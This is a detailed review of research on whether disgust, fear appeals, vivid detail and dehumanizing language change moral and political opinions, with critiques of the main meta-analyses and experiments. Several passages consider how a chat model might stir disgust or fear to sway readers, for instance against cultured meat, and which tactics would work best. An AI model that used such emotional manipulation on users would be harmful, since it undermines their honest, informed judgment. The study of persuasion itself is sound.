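Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2014), in *Trim-and-Fill is Full of It*, argue that trim-and-fill generally doesn't work, and other simulations suggest that it usually corrects too little. The blog post *trim and fill just doesnt work* (2017) describes a simulation with no true effect, in which moderate publication bias produced an average effect of 0.3 and trim-and-fill lowered it only to about 0.25. Landy and Goodwin deliberately chose a version that adds more studies and so corrects more, but this version could remove a genuine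 effect. If small experiments found large effects because they used stronger treatments, such as foul tastes, the funnel would be lopsided even if no studies were missing.

The unpublished experiments are more direct evidence of publication bias, but their average of 0.03 depends heavily on three that Goodwin himself ran with two colleagues. These were the three largest, with 995 of the 2,300 participants, and their effects were −0.15, −0.18 and 0.03. Weighted by sample size, the average of the unpublished experiments is about 0.01 with these three and 0.09 without them. The contrast between published and unpublished work is therefore less secure than it appears from the two averages. This does not make the three experiments bad, and later large replications that did not involve Goodwin also found effects near zero.

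### The argument over the upper bound

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, who ran the 2008 experiments, disputed Landy and Goodwin's interpretation in a reply titled *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Landy and Goodwin's results partly support the reply. The average effect of 0.11 was significantly above zero, and experiments using tastes or smells averaged 0.37. The meta-analysis also found an effect of 0.21 on judgments of acts with no moral content, as the moralization hypothesis predicts, but this came from only 13 studies, and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

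Landy and Goodwin raise two objections to Schnall's defence that disgust works best when people don't notice its source. First, the bitter drink produced one of the largest effects in their collection, even though the people who drank it probably knew why they felt disgusted. Second, defenders of the amplification hypothesis can explain away any failed experiment by saying that the treatment was too obvious, so the hypothesis can't be refuted until someone specifies in advance how much disgust is too much.

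Landy and Goodwin went further and called 0.11 a plausible upper bound, because many of the treatments could provoke moral disapproval as well as disgust. The toilet scene in *Trainspotting* shows a drug addict digging for his drugs, and viewers may disapprove of him. People at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there. Nearly every such experiment exposes people to something unpleasant without proper warning, and they may feel wronged. If they then judge a shoplifter harshly, it may be because they were already in a disapproving mood. Landy and Goodwin suggested asking participants afterwards whether they felt irritated with the experimenter or with anyone shown in the material.

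The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a possibility that few experiments have measured. The 95% interval around 0.11 also reaches 0.19, and other flaws would make the estimate too low. Butterfill, for instance, lists insensitive measures as a possible reason for the small effect, and adds that the theory is about intuitions while the experiments measure judgments. Landy and Goodwin (2015) defended their reading as cautious in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The effect is small on either reading. A d of 0.11 accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in moral judgments, far too little to support the claim that these judgments come mostly from gut feelings.

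### Disgust with and without a target

The subgroups in the 2025 analysis are more informative than its overall average. The last four rows of the table group studies by who the disgust was directed at and who was being morally judged. Undirected disgust is not aimed at any person.

| Studies in the 2025 analysis | Studies | Participants | g | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait disgust | 40 | 11,148 | 0.54 | 84% |
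| State disgust | 61 | 7,032 | 0.30 | 90% |
| Tastes, smells, sights, sounds or touch | 17 | 1,770 | 0.41 | 89% |
| Dirty or polluted surroundings | 7 | 1,273 | 0.05 | 85% |
| Cleansing and reminders of cleanliness or dirt | 21 | 2,307 | 0.00 | 82% |
| Undirected disgust, judgments of others | 8 | 1,315 | −0.03 | 88% |
| Disgust at others, judgments of others | 12 | 1,273 | 0.68 | 83% |
| Disgust at oneself, judgments of others | 7 | 668 | −0.21 | 90% |
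| Disgust at oneself, judgments of oneself | 7 | 964 | 0.38 | 82% |

The cleansing studies lower the average, so including them cannot explain why Salvo and colleagues found a larger effect than Landy and Goodwin did. The three kinds of treatment in the table cover only 45 of the 61 state studies. With equal weights, those 45 average about 0.16, so the other 16 must average roughly 0.7 to bring the average for all 61 up to 0.30. The average for state disgust therefore depends heavily on those 16 studies.

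Sensory disgust seems to be the exception among incidental treatments, but its average of 0.41 includes the original bitter-drink experiment and leaves out the eleven replications. Adding the replications at their pooled value of 0.10, again with equal weights, would lower the average to about 0.29. Landy and Goodwin separated the senses and found a much smaller effect for visual treatments (0.13) than for tastes and smells. In experiments where people imagined, remembered or read about something disgusting, the average was only 0.04, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.17. A language model that tried to disgust readers before raising an unrelated issue would be using this last kind of treatment.

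Small subgroups can hide real effects or suggest false ones. The p-value for undirected disgust implies an interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.4, so those eight studies alone could not exclude a moderate effect. Landy and Goodwin's narrower interval and the large replications are better evidence against a moderate effect. Salvo and colleagues also compared many other subgroups, and some of the differences they found depended on a few extreme results. Disgust appeared to affect judgments about religion (0.68, from five studies) much more than judgments about social issues (0.06, from 22), but the difference was no longer significant once they removed outliers. Removing outliers also made the differences between the four combinations of target and judgment only marginally significant.

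Landy's later review, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?*, presents the debate as thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Disgust may affect moral judgment when both are directed at the same kind of target, which would fit both meta-analyses. Salvo and colleagues favour a similar explanation, which they call a "congruence effect". Their strongest result, 0.68, came from cases where people felt disgust at others and also judged others. Landy and Goodwin's data cannot contradict this explanation because their meta-analysis included only disgust that was unrelated to the judgment.

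The two analyses largely agree that undirected disgust, such as that caused by a bad smell or a dirty room, changes people's judgments of an unrelated act very little, if at all. It is unclear whether directed disgust has a larger effect. The figure of 0.68 comes from twelve published studies whose results varied widely. The analysis combined experiments with correlational studies, so some of the disgust may have resulted from the condemnation rather than caused it.

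## Disgust directed at the moral or political issue itself

Disgust at the issue itself, or integral disgust, has a better chance of changing opinions than incidental disgust, because readers cannot attribute it to an unrelated source. If a revolting description of cultured meat disgusts them, for example, they cannot blame a bad smell or an unpleasant drink. But the effect of integral disgust is harder to isolate. Readers may feel disgusted because they already condemned cultured meat, or the description may persuade them through its claims rather than through disgust.

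### People who are easily disgusted

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires on disgust sensitivity. Donner and colleagues' meta-analysis of 512 estimates found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and harsh moral judgment, which means the two measures share about 5% of their variation. The correlation varied with the type of moral offence and was stronger for sexual disgust.

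*Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* found that people who were easily disgusted judged immoral acts more harshly, but so did people who were prone to other negative feelings. The correlation therefore doesn't suggest a special role for disgust. Landy and Piazza showed 251 Americans photographs chosen to evoke disgust, anger, sadness, fear, tension or general negative feeling, and asked them to rate how strongly they felt each one. The participants also judged six photographs of immoral acts, such as a carjacking, that contained nothing physically disgusting. Harsher judgments correlated with how easily people felt disgust (r = 0.35), anger (0.35), fear (0.34), tension (0.33) and sadness (0.43).

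Disgust-sensitive people also made harsher non-moral judgments. They rated students who did foolish things as less competent (r = −0.21) and found men's faces less attractive (r = −0.12). They liked landscapes and abstract paintings slightly more than other people did, but these correlations were small enough to be chance. Landy and Piazza concluded that people who feel any emotion strongly tend to make more extreme judgments of every kind. A simpler explanation is that some people prefer the ends of a rating scale, whatever the question.

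One of their results fits less well. When 202 people rated ten feelings in response to the same seven scenes, disgust predicted condemnation of ordinary moral offences (r = 0.30) much better than anger did (0.05). But all seven scenes involved possible sources of germs, such as mouldy leftovers or a stranger's bloody cut. The scenes made hardly anyone angry, so they were a poor test of how easily people get angry.

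The moral view may also come before the disgust. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) compared people who had given up meat for moral reasons with people who had done so for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, although the two groups liked it about equally. The researchers treated the disgust as a result of moralization, in which something morally neutral becomes a matter of right and wrong. Their comparison cannot rule out that people were disgusted by meat first and developed moral objections later.

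### A bad smell and attitudes to gay men

The best-known experiment on disgust and a political subject falls between incidental and integral disgust. In 2012, Yoel Inbar, David Pizarro and Paul Bloom reported that people in a foul-smelling room rated gay men less warmly than people in an ordinary room did. The smell did not consistently affect ratings of several other groups. The smell was unrelated to gay men, but some participants may already have associated gay sex with disgust, and the smell may have strengthened that association. If so, incidental disgust might affect opinions only on subjects that people already find somewhat disgusting, which for many people would include cultured meat.

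But the sample was small, and when researchers ask about many groups, one can stand out by chance. In 2013 Cunningham, Forestell and Dickter also reported that induced disgust affected responses to gay men and lesbians. The finding has not yet had a large preregistered test, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. Since the large experiments on smells, tastes and memories found almost no effect on moral judgments, it would be unwise to rely on this finding without such a test.

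### Photographs of abortion

*Moralization Through Moral Shock* (Wisneski and Skitka, 2017) used pictures of the moral issue itself, abortion, to evoke disgust. Participants did what they thought was a recognition task, saying as quickly as possible whether a picture or a word had appeared on a screen. The task had six pictures and six words. Depending on the group, the pictures showed aborted fetuses, abused animals, toilets overflowing with faeces, or everyday objects such as chairs. Each picture appeared for either 250 milliseconds, long enough to see it, or 14 milliseconds, too short for conscious awareness. In what they believed was a separate study, participants then reported their position on abortion and their moral conviction about it, meaning how far that position reflected their sense of right and wrong.

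Moral conviction about abortion rose only among people who had consciously seen the photographs of fetuses. *Attitude moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) reports that a second experiment replicated this result, and that disgust statistically accounted for the increase while perceived harm and anger did not. In a pilot study, even the pictures shown for 14 milliseconds had an effect, since people exposed to them thought that abstract paintings conveyed more disgust. The pictures of toilets and abused animals were also disgusting but did not affect moral conviction about abortion, which fits the evidence that disgust from an unrelated source has little effect.

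However, none of the groups saw a picture that was about abortion but not disgusting, such as a clinic or an ultrasound scan. The photographs of fetuses were the only ones related to abortion, and they may have reminded people of the issue or shown them what an abortion involves. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of disgust from the effect of the subject matter.

Greater moral conviction also doesn't necessarily mean greater opposition to abortion. Supporters of legal abortion can hold their view with great moral conviction, so photographs that raise conviction might harden both sides without changing anyone's position. In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust*, May (2018) similarly concludes that campaigners who display repulsive images of abortion "convince few, even if they rally their base", because disgust at best slightly strengthens an existing moral belief.

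Skitka and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed a large sample of Americans in September 2012 and again shortly before that year's presidential election. People who felt more hostile towards the candidate they opposed came to see their view of him as more of a moral matter. Neither fear nor beliefs about the harm he would do as president predicted this change. But the measure of hostility combined disgust with anger, and the study was observational, so hostility may not have caused the change.

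Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan (2020) got a different result from a stricter test, reported in *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization*. They preregistered a high-powered experiment that tried to make people feel either disgust or anger and tracked changes in each person's moral conviction. The treatment produced anger but not disgust, and it had no effect on moral conviction. In an unplanned analysis, people who perceived more harm became more morally convinced over time, while disgust, anger and sadness made no difference.

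The disgust treatment failed its manipulation check, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of disgust. The Japanese experiment on disgusting memories had the same problem. The experiment provides better evidence about anger, which people did feel and which changed nothing. The result for abortion photographs therefore rests on two experiments by the same pair of researchers, and no large preregistered test has confirmed it.

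### Videos about eating meat

People may need to see disturbing material repeatedly before an issue becomes a moral one for them. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) followed people for weeks as they encountered arguments and images about the suffering of farm animals. The first study tracked 611 students on a psychology course whose lecturer often discussed animal welfare. In the second, 239 American meat-eaters watched three sets of videos over about a month and answered questionnaires before, between and after them.

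People who felt worse about eating meat at one point tended to see it as more of a moral issue at the next, even after Feinberg and colleagues controlled for how strongly they had held that view before. The researchers had planned to examine guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage and sadness separately, but averaged them into a single score because people's answers about the six emotions were so closely related. The studies therefore show that unpleasant feelings about meat predict moralization, but they can't show whether disgust does so on its own.

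The other strong predictor was what the researchers call moral piggybacking, connecting an issue with principles one already holds. For example, someone who believes that needless killing is wrong may come to apply this belief to meat. The belief that eating meat makes animals suffer was a weaker predictor, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the emotions in the same analysis. This may be partly because they measured the belief with one question and the emotions with six, and averaging several answers reduces random error.

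The videos affected participants differently. Feinberg and colleagues sorted the 239 participants by how their answers changed and found that 57 had moralized meat-eating more over time, 46 had barely changed, and 136 had moralized it less. They attribute the declines to reactance, the tendency to resist a message that feels like pressure. The declines were small, at about 0.05 points per questionnaire on a five-point scale, compared with rises of 0.41 among those who moralized meat-eating more. Weighting the three trends by group size gives an average rise of roughly a quarter of a point over the month.

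Even this modest increase may not be entirely due to the videos, because the study had no control group that watched something else. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. And sorting people by how their answers changed will produce a group that rose and a group that fell even if much of the change is random. The people who moralized meat-eating said they were more willing to eat less meat or become vegetarian, but they were only stating an intention at the end of the study, and the researchers did not check what anyone ate.

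### Political rhetoric and backlash

Studies that use photographs and videos are only indirect evidence of what a text could do. In *The Gag Reflex*, Gadarian and van der Vort (2018) studied political language because politicians who want to disgust an audience have to use words and images. They analysed a national American survey from 1993 and ran two studies of their own. In one, they asked some people to describe in vivid detail something about gay men and lesbians that had disgusted them, and asked others to describe whatever came to mind. The participants then rated how disgusted and sickened they felt and gave their opinions on gay rights.

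Gadarian and van der Vort concluded that disgust rhetoric can strongly influence attitudes, particularly on sexual matters, but also makes some people angry with the speaker. Disgust and anger were closely correlated (0.67), so the same people often felt both, but they had opposite effects on opinion. Measuring only the average change in opinion could hide these effects, because they would partly cancel out.

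The instructions may have encouraged the backlash. Their examples of what might have disgusted people included statements in the media and the way ordinary people talk about gay men and lesbians, so a supporter of gay rights could follow them by writing about a bigoted speech. Asking people to produce their own disgusting material also differs from showing them somebody else's, since they are likely to choose whatever they already find convincing.

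The political scientist Scott Clifford reported in 2019 that emotional framing in written messages, including appeals to disgust and anger, can moralize and polarize political attitudes. Polarization is a mixed result for a persuader because some readers move the wrong way. A frame also contains an argument, so the emotion may not be what changed people's views. In earlier work on threats such as disease, Clifford and Jennifer Jerit found that disgust can reduce how much people learn, whereas anxiety tends to make them look for information. A repulsive description of cultured meat might likewise put readers off the rest of an article, including its arguments for a ban.

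### Is it the disgust or the harm?

A repulsive description of cultured meat might change opinions only because readers infer that the meat is harmful. Schein, Ritter and Gray argue in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* that perceived harm explains most of the connection between disgust and condemnation. In their view, people judge an act immoral when they perceive someone making a victim suffer. This applies even to acts that psychologists consider harmless, because the people judging those acts may still see harm in them.

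In their first study, they asked 169 Americans about same-sex marriage. Disgust sensitivity correlated with moral condemnation (r = 0.33), but a questionnaire on whether the world is a dangerous place correlated more strongly (r = 0.60). They then used mediation analysis, which divides a statistical association into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable:

total = direct + (disgust → harm) × (harm → condemnation)

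With political views and age held constant, the figures were

0.32 = 0.09 + 0.43 × 0.54

Perceived harm accounted for 72% of the total, and the remaining 0.09 was not significantly different from zero. A second study, in which 145 people reacted to religious and anti-religious statements, found the same proportion. In a third, 169 people rated 24 acts, eight of which were plainly harmful, such as stealing from a neighbour. For the other 16, the association between disgust and immorality fell from 0.51 to 0.05 once the analysis controlled for how harmful and weird people thought each act was.

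Despite these figures, a repulsive text could still persuade people indirectly, if disgust makes them see harm and the harm makes them condemn. The same correlations would also arise if beliefs about harm caused both the disgust and the condemnation, in which case a persuader would do better to focus on harm. Or people might condemn an act first and then call it harmful to justify themselves, as Haidt's model suggests. Schein and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses cannot establish causes, but they point to other experiments in which simply telling people that an act had made others suffer led to much stronger condemnation.

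Differences between the measures bias the comparison somewhat towards harm. In the first study, the short disgust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.67 and the danger questionnaire 0.94. Random error weakens correlations, and dividing each correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability corrects for this. The corrected correlations are about 0.40 for disgust and 0.62 for danger, which is a smaller gap but still a clear one. More seriously, the danger questionnaire asked about danger in society, not harm from same-sex marriage. One item asked whether the country was "rotting from within", a phrase that itself suggests disgust.

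Experiments on attaching disgust to an issue have produced conflicting results. Disgust, not harm, accounted for the effect of the abortion photographs, but in the preregistered study by Wisneski and colleagues, harm predicted moralization and disgust did not. Adding more questions about harm and disgust is unlikely to resolve the conflict, because the answers influence one another. The experiment with ginger capsules took a better approach by changing people's nausea while keeping the description the same, but it still needs a large replication.

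### What people mean by "disgusted"

All of these studies depend on people reporting their disgust accurately, but the word is ambiguous. In *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition*, Piazza, Landy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Robin Nabi asked people to recall things that had made them feel a particular emotion. The word "disgust" brought back memories of lying, cheating and unfairness, much as "anger" did, while "grossed out" brought back blood, vomit and dead bodies. In other experiments, people reported nausea, gagging or loss of appetite only when an offence involved something that might carry disease. A reader who says that a policy disgusts them may therefore mean only that they strongly disapprove of it.

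Facial expressions have the same problem. Observers often interpret the standard disgust face, with its wrinkled nose and raised upper lip, as anger. They are less likely to see anger in a "sick face", the expression of someone about to vomit. When asked to match faces to situations, people pair the sick face with spoiled milk and dirty toilets, and the standard face with bullying and theft.

The link between disgust and opposition to genetically modified food depends on how researchers measure disgust. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that disgust underlies this opposition, especially among people who would ban such food however great the benefits and small the risks. In 2017 Edward Royzman and two colleagues responded with a narrower measure. They asked people whether unpleasant scenes made them feel sensations such as gagging, and the answers had almost no correlation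 with opposition to modified food. Responses using the word "disgusting" did correlate with opposition (r = 0.25), but the best predictor was feeling "creeped out", which Royzman's group interpreted as sensitivity to a possible threat.

Inbar and Scott objected that nausea is too narrow a definition of disgust because, on the pathogen-avoidance account, someone can recoil from a stranger's sores without wanting to vomit. Royzman's group replied with an experiment that divided 922 participants among three ways of reporting their feelings about genetically modified food itself.

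| How people reported their feelings | Everyone | People who wanted a ban regardless of risks and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "disgusted" when the only alternative was "angry" | 62.2% | 73.3% |
| Chose "grossed out" from twelve feelings | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Used a word for disgust in a free description | 1.7% | 4.3% |

With only two options, people who were worried or felt nothing much still had to choose between disgust and anger, so the high figures in the first row are weak evidence of how common disgust is. But the comparison exaggerates the drop, because the list of twelve replaced "disgusted" with "grossed out" and also offered "creeped out" and "bothered", which may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen disgust. In the free descriptions, only 14% of people mentioned any emotion, so the absence of disgust is not very surprising. Among opponents, 65% discussed only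 harms and risks.

The dispute matters for cultured meat, which people also tend to regard as unnatural food made by scientists. Reassuring evidence might change opponents' minds if they are mainly worried about their health, but it may help much less if they feel sick at the thought of eating cultured meat. Researchers cannot distinguish these two groups with a survey that offers only the word "disgusted".

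### Condemning the person instead of the act

Disgust may influence what people think of a person more than what they think of an act. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) reports four experiments, none of them preregistered. In the first, 275 Americans read about a man called John, who snacked on either chips or dead skin from his feet while watching television. He then shoplifted or masturbated in the toilet of a convenience store. On seven-point scales, people rated John as more disgusting when he ate skin (5.37 against 3.94) and as having a more immoral character (4.59 against 3.72, d = 0.51). But they did not judge his offence significantly more wrong or more deserving of punishment.

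People may have been reacting to the strangeness of John's habit rather than to disgust, so the second experiment, with 238 students, compared a man with disgusting habits to a man whose habits were odd but clean, such as obsessively collecting and discarding ordinary objects. When each man committed the same offence, the students judged the one with disgusting habits to be the more immoral person, though by a smaller margin than in the first experiment (d = 0.35). When each did something kind, they gave him less credit for good character than the other man (d = 0.43). They again judged the actions themselves about the same.

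This suggests that calling the makers of cultured meat filthy might damage their reputation more than the case for their product. It is less clear whether readers would have to feel disgusted. Participants in the second experiment reported the same amount of disgust whichever man had committed the offence, but they did so after reading about both men, so the comparison was unlikely to show a difference. Piazza and colleagues suggest that people often judge an act by whether it would disgust others, without feeling disgusted themselves. In one study, people's belief that spitting at the dinner table would upset somebody predicted their condemnation of it much better than their own disgust did. A text could use this by stating that most people find cultured meat repulsive, which readers can accept without feeling any disgust.

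## Emotional messages between people: fear, vivid detail and moral outrage

Researchers have studied some other emotions more than disgust. Health agencies have tried to frighten smokers since the 1950s, and political campaigns rely on outrage. An emotional message may lead readers to feel something, pass the message on, change an attitude, or act. Most experiments measure only one or two of these effects, and each is a poor predictor of the others.

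### Whether words produce the feeling

A chat model works mostly through text, so its words must first produce the emotion. The Japanese experiment on disgusting memories failed to do this, but that is unusual. In 2020 Dana Joseph and colleagues combined 874 samples in which researchers had tried to change people's mood. Attempts to worsen mood had an average effect of 1.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.91 for attempts to improve it. Both effects are very large for this field.

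Film is among the strongest methods of changing people's mood. According to *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (2019), unpleasant clips make people feel worse by 1.49 standard deviations and more stirred up by 1.77. Text can also work. *Plain Texts as an Online Mood-Induction Procedure* describes an experiment in which people read one of six short texts online, without pictures or music. The texts changed their mood in the intended direction compared with two control groups, and the gloomy texts worked better than the cheerful ones. But the readers' estimates of how likely various misfortunes were proved a poor measure of their mood, so they could evidently feel worse without becoming reliably more pessimistic.

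The best medium for evoking an emotion depends on the emotion. Lench, Flores and Bench found in 2011 that pictures were the most effective overall, but for anger they did worse than memories, imagined scenes and staged provocations. But pictures of mutilated bodies or excrement produce more disgust than imagined scenes do, even when the script asks people to picture a public toilet full of diarrhoea. A writer is therefore probably at less of a disadvantage with anger than with disgust. Anger usually depends on understanding that somebody has behaved badly, which a sentence can convey as well as a photograph.

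These figures probably overstate how strongly a chat model could affect an ordinary reader's feelings. Experimenters often tell participants to immerse themselves in a scene, and in 1996 Rainer Westermann and colleagues found larger effects when participants received such instructions and smaller ones when they did not know the study's purpose. Lench and colleagues likewise found larger effects when researchers used no cover story. Some participants may have reported the feeling they thought the researchers wanted. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has no experimenter to please and can stop at any point. Text can still clearly produce unpleasant feelings, but it is harder to determine how much those feelings persuade.

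### Fear appeals

A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, covering 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a less frightening one or with no message, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.29, or about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. This is more than twice the average effect of incidental disgust on moral judgment.

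Researchers asked only 71 of the samples how afraid they felt. In those samples, the frightening messages raised fear by 1.00 standard deviation and changed the persuasive outcomes by 0.30 standard deviations. So even if fear caused the whole effect, a large increase in fear would have produced only a modest change in attitudes and behaviour. Fear probably didn't cause all of it, because the messages also differed in what they claimed. Tannenbaum and colleagues add that the messages may have worked partly by evoking disgust or anger.

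Their comparisons between kinds of message give some idea of what the claims contribute. "Severity" means that the message described worse consequences than the comparison message, and "susceptibility" means that it stressed the reader's own risk more.

| Fear appeals | Samples | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Raised severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
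| Raised susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
| Raised severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Raised neither | 17 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
| Told people they could avert the danger | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Did not tell them | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommended a single action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
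| Text | 93 | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Pictures or video | 73 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |

The 17 samples in the "neither" row come closest to testing fear alone, because their messages were meant to be more frightening than the comparison messages but did not describe a worse danger or a greater personal risk. Their effect of 0.12 was not significantly different from zero, and it was smaller than the effect of messages that raised both severity and susceptibility. This suggests that frightening messages persuade largely by telling people that something bad is likely to happen to them. But there were only 17 samples, and the studies also differed in other ways.

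Making a message more frightening seems to help only up to a point. In 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening version did no better than the moderate one (d = −0.05). The interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest gain or loss is possible.

Text did at least as well as pictures and video. The two intervals overlap, so the advantage of text may be chance, but there is no sign that fear appeals need images. For a language model, this matters more than the fact that film is better at producing raw emotion.

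### Telling people what they can do

Many theories of fear appeals predict that fear persuades only when people believe they can protect themselves. Someone who feels helpless may deal with the fear instead of the danger by looking away or deciding that the message is exaggerated. Researchers therefore add efficacy statements, which assure readers that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out. In the meta-analysis, messages with such a statement had about twice the effect of messages without one.

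In a 1966 experiment by G. C. Chu, a message recommended a single protective step to 713 participants in three groups. The threat's effect on behaviour was d = 0.36 when the message gave people little reason to trust that step, 0.52 when it gave them some reason and 1.71 when it gave them a strong one. More recent pooled evidence suggests that promising readers that a step works matters more than assuring them that they can carry it out.

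*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) applied stricter criteria and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It included only six experiments, all of which varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did afterwards. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). On these figures, explaining the remedy to people who are already frightened would change behaviour more than frightening people who already have a good remedy.

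The two teams disagree about messages that offer no way to avoid the threat. Tannenbaum's estimate for them is 0.21, while Peters and colleagues found no effect. This may be partly because Tannenbaum's average includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. In Tannenbaum's data, messages that stressed only the severity of the threat significantly affected attitudes and intentions, but the interval for behaviour, −0.08 to 0.42, included zero. Peters and colleagues also had only six experiments, which are too few to rule out a small effect.

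Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody has identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but some fear appeals may still do so. The results varied widely (I² = 85%). Given the narrow interval around the average effect of 0.29, this implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.48. If they follow a normal curve, about a quarter of them are below zero. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, for example, smokers who received the more frightening message were much less likely to do what it recommended (d = −1.57). Some of this variation must come from small or badly run experiments, but if fear appeals do sometimes backfire, researchers cannot yet predict when.

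Studies of fear appeals offer better evidence of lasting effects than the disgust experiments do. In 27 samples, researchers measured the outcome more than two weeks after the message, and the average effect was 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for those that didn't. A standard test found no publication bias, and larger samples did not show smaller effects. The main limit is that about four-fifths of the samples concerned health, where the danger is to the reader, who can often do something about it. Only 13 dealt with the environment or society (d = 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45). A text warning that cultured meat might harm the reader, with a petition to sign at the end, would fit the pattern of successful appeals better than one predicting the slow decline of ranching.

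### Graphic warnings on cigarettes

Cigarette packs allow a closer comparison between emotion and information. A text warning may state that smoking causes cancer, and a graphic warning adds a photograph of a tumour. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictures did better than text on 12 of 17 outcomes. They held attention longer, provoked stronger emotions, made attitudes to smoking more negative and increased people's intention to quit or never to start. It also cites an earlier review, limited to smoking behaviour, that found no evidence that the pictures worked, though most of the studies in that review were observational.

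Intentions predict behaviour only to some extent. In a 2016 trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues put pictorial or text warnings on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of the smokers with pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text. At the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. In 2021, David Strong and colleagues reported a three-month trial with 357 smokers, in which graphic packs made people think more about quitting but didn't change how much they smoked or how many gave up. This trial was too small to detect a difference of two percentage points, so it doesn't contradict the first. If pictures do change behaviour, they change it for only a few smokers in every hundred.

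Lee, Chun and Lee (2020), in *The Role of Negative Emotions Pre- and Post-Implementation of Graphic Health Warnings*, questioned 246 South Korean smokers before and after their government put warning pictures on every cigarette pack. On average, neither their intention to quit nor their estimate of the risk changed immediately. Smokers who reacted to the pictures with stronger negative emotions became more motivated to quit, and a rise in the risk they perceived statistically accounted for this link. The study had no control group, and smokers who were already worried about their health may have reacted more strongly to the pictures.

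Emotion may also make people pay more attention to information. In *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015) gave smokers modified packs for four weeks. The graphic warnings made them feel worse about smoking, and those who felt worse tended to examine the warning more closely, trust it more and rate the risk higher. If this is how the warnings work, persuading by feeling and persuading by fact are not entirely separate. But Clifford and Jerit found that disgust can also reduce how much people learn.

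### Vivid detail

In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vivid messages and found little evidence that concrete, colourful detail makes a message more persuasive, though marketers and lawyers commonly assume it does. Lively wording, photographs and video usually made no difference to people's judgments. Individual case histories were the exception and often persuaded people more than statistics did. Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason, because people tend to neglect statistics anyway.

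Even when vivid detail has an effect, the effect can be limited, as a mock trial by Robert Reyes, William Thompson and Gordon Bower (1980) shows. Participants read about a man accused of drunk driving who had bumped into a table at a party and knocked a bowl to the floor. In the vivid version, the bowl held guacamole, which splattered over a white shag carpet, a detail with no bearing on how drunk he was. Vividness made no difference to judgments of guilt on the day, but two days later participants leaned towards whichever side had presented its evidence more vividly, perhaps because they remembered that evidence better. An experiment that stops after a few minutes would miss this delayed effect.

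Vivid detail can also weaken a message. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, proposed that the effect of vivid detail depends on what it brings to mind, so a vivid message that prompts people to recall unfavourable things about a product will put them off it. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, argued that vivid details help when they fit the theme of the message and distract from it when they don't. On this view, a description of grey flesh should help an argument that cultured meat is unsafe, but may distract from one about ranchers' incomes.

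Taylor and Thompson called the vividness effect "elusive", and Blondé and Girandola (2016) used the same word in the title of their meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Many choices in message design have the same problem. Across 1,149 studies of thirty such choices, such as telling a story or stressing losses instead of gains, the average effect is typically a correlation of about 0.10, or a d of 0.2. The results also vary so much that the option with the better average may do worse the next time somebody uses it. Adding repulsive detail to an argument is another choice of this kind, so a writer has little reason to expect a large or dependable gain from it.

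### Calling immigrants vermin

Metaphors that compare people to vermin, parasites or disease are meant to provoke both disgust and hostility. In survey experiments reported by Stephen Utych in 2018, Americans read about immigrants in either dehumanizing or ordinary language. The dehumanizing language made their attitudes to immigration more negative, and increases in anger and disgust statistically accounted for the change. As with the abortion photographs, this kind of analysis cannot prove that the emotions caused the change. A writer who says that immigrants "infest" a city is also claiming that there are too many of them and that they do damage, and those claims could change attitudes too.

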